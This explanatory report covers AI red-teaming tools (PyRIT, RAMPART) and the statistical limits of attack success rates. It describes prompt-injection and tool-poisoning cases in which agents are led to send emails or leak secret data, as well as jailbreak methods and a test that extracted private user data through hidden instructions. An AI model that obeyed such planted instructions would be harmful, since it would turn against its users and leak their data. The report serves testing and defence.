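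Newer releases of PyRIT have addressed some of the complaints. The evaluation's scripts use orchestrators, which PyRIT began to replace in September 2025, nine months before the evaluation appeared. Built-in scenarios have largely resolved the complaint about a shortage of ready-made tests, and a wider choice of targets has largely resolved the one about limited connections beyond Microsoft's and OpenAI's services. The graphical interface helps with reporting, though a security manager may still want a summary that someone has to write.

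The complaint about beginners is partly out of date for similar reasons. A new user can start a scan with one command, but choosing the attacker model and the scorer still takes knowledge. The evaluators point out that models vary in how well they write and judge attacks, so testers have to spend time comparing them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, which promotes Dreadnode's rival product, makes much the same criticism of PyRIT, garak and promptfoo. Its first author, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, was one of PyRIT's original engineers and knows the tool well. But the paper's only experiment ran Dreadnode's own agent against one model. No users tried the different tools side by side, so the paper can't show how much harder PyRIT is to use.

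### RAMPART and what agents do

The gap in observing agents is harder to close from within PyRIT, and Microsoft has addressed it with RAMPART, the PyRIT-based testing tool released in May 2026. RAMPART's tests run in pytest, a widely used testing program for Python. Microsoft intends PyRIT for security researchers examining a finished system from outside, and RAMPART for engineers still building one.

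An example in Microsoft's *RAMPART Documentation* shows the difference in scoring. The test hides an instruction in material that the agent will read, then asks the agent to summarise some quarterly reports. RAMPART fails the agent if it called its email tool, even if its summary looks harmless. Engineers can combine this check with other built-in ones, which look for particular text in the reply or for a side effect, such as a change to a file. In the earlier online shop example, a test could check whether the chatbot had looked up another customer's order, even if its reply never mentioned the order.

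Testing with RAMPART takes engineers more work than running a scan, because they have to write an adapter, the code that connects RAMPART to their agent. The test relies on what the adapter reports. If the adapter leaves out a tool call, RAMPART may pass an agent that has just sent an email it shouldn't have. Microsoft lists only one type of attack so far, prompt injection, and says it will add more. RAMPART therefore doesn't yet address the Cloud Security Alliance's points about several agents working together or about behaviour that drifts over a long task.

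A measurement from November 2026 supports the decision to check actions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) examines attacks that use tampered tools to turn an agent against its user. The researchers planted a secret marker and set up a destination to receive it, then counted an attack only if the agent had verifiably carried out the harmful action. Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Other benchmarks count a tool call as soon as the agent intends to make it, and report rates of up to 72.8%. They also use different tests, so the counting method may explain only part of the gap. But an agent can intend a call that never goes through, and only checking the outcome would reveal that.

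The researchers also searched the transcripts of agents that had apparently resisted, in case any had sent the secret somewhere unexpected, and found none that had. RAMPART's users could take the same precaution, since a test that looks only for a call to the email tool would miss an agent that leaked the data through a web request.

The published evidence that RAMPART works in practice comes from Microsoft. Siva Kumar, the red team's founder, told Help Net Security (*Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*) that the company's incident response team had used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of a reported vulnerability. Engineers then applied fixes and reran the variants to see whether the fixes held. Siva Kumar said this reduced weeks of expert work to hours, the same saving Microsoft claimed for PyRIT two years earlier. The article doesn't give the number of variants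 that worked before or after the fixes.

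## What an automated scan can show about a model's safety

After scanning a model, a team might claim that one attack worked, that a certain share of the attacks worked, or that the model is safe. A single example can prove that an attack worked if someone reads the reply and confirms it. If a shop's chatbot gives a stranger a customer's real address, the shop has a leak, however many other prompts failed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and leave it out of their criticism of attack success rates. All six work at Microsoft, whose Foundry service reports such rates to customers.

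An attack success rate summarizes the results of many attacks, so its meaning depends on which attacks the tester sent, how many tries each one got and how the scorer judged the replies. To call the model safe, the team also has to show that the tested attacks resemble the ones the model will face and decide what failure rate it can accept.

### When every attack fails

If a scan makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the model's true failure rate may still be above zero. At a rate of 0.3%, about one such scan in 20 would find no failures by chance, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of attempts.

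A failure rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure, since a company might tolerate 3,000 offensive jokes but not 3,000 leaked addresses.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would show no failures in a scan.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
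|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that researchers often reuse, has 520 prompts. A clean result on it is good evidence against a failure that happens once in 100 requests, but a model that fails once in 10,000 would pass about 95% of the time. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, but argues that no benchmark of practical size is enough to rule out failures below a certain rate.

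These calculations assume independent attempts, but a scanner's prompts are often variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation is likely to refuse the rest. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction treats 1,000 prompts as about 290 independent ones, which raises the limit from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur also counts a series of messages, each adapted to the last reply, as one attempt, so a ten-turn PyRIT conversation counts only once.

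The 0.3% limit applies only to prompts like those in the scan, so running more of them can't make up for a missing kind of attack. If the scan included no translated prompts, for example, the limit does not cover how often they would succeed. Resistance to known attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to new ones. Developers may also have trained the model to refuse well-known prompts without making it better at recognising the same request in other words. Attackers adapt to whatever a defence blocks, so a model that withstands a fixed list of prompts may still fail against someone persistent.

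A tester can make a clean result more informative by running the same scan on a model known to have the weakness. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a scan breaks the weak model nine times in ten and an acceptable model once in ten. The acceptable model is then nine times as likely to produce a clean run. If the scan instead breaks the acceptable model 85% of the time, that model is only 1.5 times as likely to produce a clean run, even though the scan still breaks the weak model just as often. According to Kaur, AI laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how their tests perform on them.

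### When the attacker can try again

An attack that works 1% of the time can still be serious because an attacker can repeat it. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after 100 tries and about 98% after 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues take the number 392 from a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak a Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, had a reported success rate of 89%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds a computed string of characters to the prompt, had 31%. But the comparison used the most promising of 392 replies to each request for Generation Exploitation and only one reply for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, so the figures don't show which method is better.

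Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each. With the model set to write very randomly, 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. In an earlier study that used about as many tries, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model. The scorers weren't identical, so the five-point gap means little, but the result still suggests that repetition can account for much of a sophisticated method's apparent success. PyRIT's users can check for this by giving the undisguised objective as many tries as the disguised versions.

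An average success rate isn't enough to predict the effect of repeating the prompts. If every prompt in a set works 1% of the time, about 63% of them will succeed at least once in 100 tries. If one prompt in 100 always works and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but repeating the prompts won't make any more of them succeed. Testers need the results for each prompt to tell these cases apart.

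### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

A scorer catches some share of the real successes, its detection rate, and wrongly counts some share of the failed attacks, its false-alarm rate. If a tester knows both, rearranging an equation from Chouldechova and colleagues gives the true success rate:

True rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a scan detects 63% of successful attacks and reports a 10% success rate, the true rate depends on how often it mistakes failed attacks for successes. The 63% corresponds to the 37% error rate that Brokman and colleagues gave for one group of garak's tests. With no false alarms, the true rate is 10 ÷ 63, or 15.9%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it is (10 − 5) ÷ (63 − 5), or 8.6%. The reported rate could therefore be well below the true rate or slightly above it. To find out which, someone has to check samples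 of both the apparent failures and the apparent successes by hand.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the scorer misses successful attacks. If it catches only 63% of them, the upper limit on the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts with no detected successes rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%.

Testers have to measure the scorer's false positive and false negative rates separately for each model they compare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that each fail half the time, and a scorer that judges 80% of each model's replies correctly. The expected attack success rates, as measured by the scorer, are still 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

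False alarms also build up over repeated tries. If a scorer wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, an attack that gets 100 independent harmless replies has a 99% chance of having at least one counted as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that tries many altered versions of a prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it had the lowest success rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

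The same researchers collected 6,642 human labels and found that four automated judges did little better than chance on average. But people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up the bulk of many scans, so the finding doesn't apply to a whole scan.

### Deciding what counts as harm

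The correction works only if testers have first defined what counts as a success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left it to the scoring model.

The researchers then applied eight automated scorers to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. The resulting attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable under one scorer and Llama 3 under another, while one researcher's own labels showed little difference between them. The first scorer had missed many successful attacks on Llama 3 that requested misinformation, such as fake news. The second had counted many of Llama 3's refusals as successes, mostly refusals of requests about bombs and other weapons.

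All eight scorers agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of them failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher had labelled as successes. High overall agreement can therefore hide disagreement about the replies that matter most. The success rate also depended on the threshold. On a scale from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. PyRIT's users make the same kind of choice when they set a scorer's threshold.

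Whoever chooses the prompts also has to judge which requests are harmful. The 160 requests in the repetition experiment came from a set intended to break AI companies' rules, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A model can get a high attack success rate on such a set by answering harmless questions.

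*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test run in September 2026 by Scale, an AI company that sells red teaming. Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. One open-weight model, which anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from the leading developers stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

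A language model classified a reply as a violation if it was offensive rather than defensive and specific enough to act on. The rates would probably have been higher if any explanation of an attack had counted, and lower if only working code had. But all six models were tested with the same prompts and rule, so the definition alone can't easily explain the gap between 44% and 1%. The low scores are less conclusive, because a rate just under 1% can still mean 18 violations and each prompt was a single message. Oathout and colleagues recommend also testing models as coding agents that write and run code. They consider refusing a legitimate security question a failure too, but the violation rate doesn't measure such refusals.

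### The "security theater" critique

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every AI risk comes close to security theater, which reassures people without making them much safer. They examined six red-teaming exercises, including ones on GPT-4, Bing Chat and Anthropic's Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, who should do it or what to report.

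All six red-teaming exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three produced public examples of the harmful behaviour, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Recruits from crowdworking sites and public events, who usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task, tended to focus on harms that were easy to produce.

A developer may fix the problems that testing finds before releasing a model, so the release doesn't prove that the testing was for show. The six cases come from public reports, and companies may do more in private. Feffer and colleagues also found that red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed. They published the paper a month before Microsoft released PyRIT, so it doesn't evaluate the tool.

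The critique still applies to a company that scans a product, publishes a low attack success rate and doesn't explain what it tested. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for red teams, including what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for the fixes, but PyRIT can't determine either one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that the field focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models, which are what scanners are best at finding.

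### Automated and manual attacks

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual attacks using records from Crucible, a free site where people practise attacking AI systems. The researchers work at Dreadnode, which runs the site. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, many of which involved getting a model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The site verified each solution, so these results don't depend on a scorer's opinion about harm.

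However, the users chose their own methods, and those willing to write a program may have been more skilled or more determined. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. The researchers sorted the sessions partly by number of attempts, with initial rules that labelled any session with more than 1,000 as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual.

The number of attempts alone could produce a large gap. An attack with a 1% chance of success per independent try would succeed at least once about 8% of the time in eight tries and 99% of the time in 472. The comparison is therefore better evidence for making many attempts than for the quality of automated attacks, though that is still a good reason to use a tool that makes repeated attempts easy.

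Mulla and colleagues recommend having people devise a strategy and software carry it out. Their success rates don't directly support this, since purely automated work succeeded 76.9% of the time and mixed work 63.1%. The mixed approach may look worse than it is if people used it on harder challenges. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated work, but this gap may partly reflect which challenges people chose to automate, since few would write a program for one they could solve by hand in two minutes.

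Newer attacker models strengthen the case for automation. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that was trained to attack other models and did substantially better than human red-teamers on a set of prompt-injection tests. The model wrote new attacks for scenarios that people had already attacked. The researchers caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that the model would not consider.

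### Microsoft's case for combining people and tools

Microsoft launched PyRIT as an aid to manual testing and leaves the strategy and the first set of harmful prompts to the tester. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, automation lets a team try more kinds of attack and repeat them, while people decide which harms matter, design attacks on whole systems and interpret unfamiliar results. The Microsoft team considers language models adequate for simple scoring, such as spotting hate speech, but has called in experts to judge content in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

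People can add to what an automated scan finds, as one of the team's operations shows. The testers used prompts in less common languages to discover an application's internal functions, then hid instructions that made the application write a script to run those functions. The script gave them private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand and had to understand how the parts of the application fitted together. In another operation, the testers used a malicious file to exploit outdated video-processing software, a weakness that a scan sending only jailbreak prompts would have missed.

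This approach partly answers the objections about new attacks and adaptive attackers, because skilled testers can look beyond a fixed list. It also lets a team define harm for a particular product before scoring begins. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes red teaming as never complete, with the aim of making attacks more expensive. It also distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking, which compares models on a common set of tests.

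Success rates aren't comparable if the prompts, scorers or numbers of tries differ, even when people are involved in the testing. Human involvement also doesn't help a customer who has no one qualified to plan the scan or read the replies.

### Repeating a scan after a change

Several of these problems become smaller when a team compares two versions of the same system and keeps the prompts, number of tries, model settings, attacker model and scorer the same as far as possible. If the scorer is too strict, it is likely to be too strict for both versions. The team should still check some replies by hand, because a new version may write differently and cause different scoring mistakes.

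A confirmed attack can become a permanent test, which the team runs after every change to see whether the weakness has returned. If the attack works only some of the time, one failed try is not enough to show that it has been fixed. An attack that originally worked in 20% of tries would fail ten times out of ten about 11% of the time even without a fix. With fourteen tries, that chance falls below 5%. The team should also test reworded versions, in case the fix blocks only the original wording.

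Small improvements take far more testing to confirm. Kaur estimates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%. Large differences are much easier to detect, even with imperfect scorers. Wan and colleagues tested eight scorers, and by every one's results, disabling a model's refusal mechanism beat adding a computed string to the prompt by 58 to 91 percentage points. A modest scan before each release can therefore catch a serious loss of protection, though it may miss a doubling in the rate of a rare failure.
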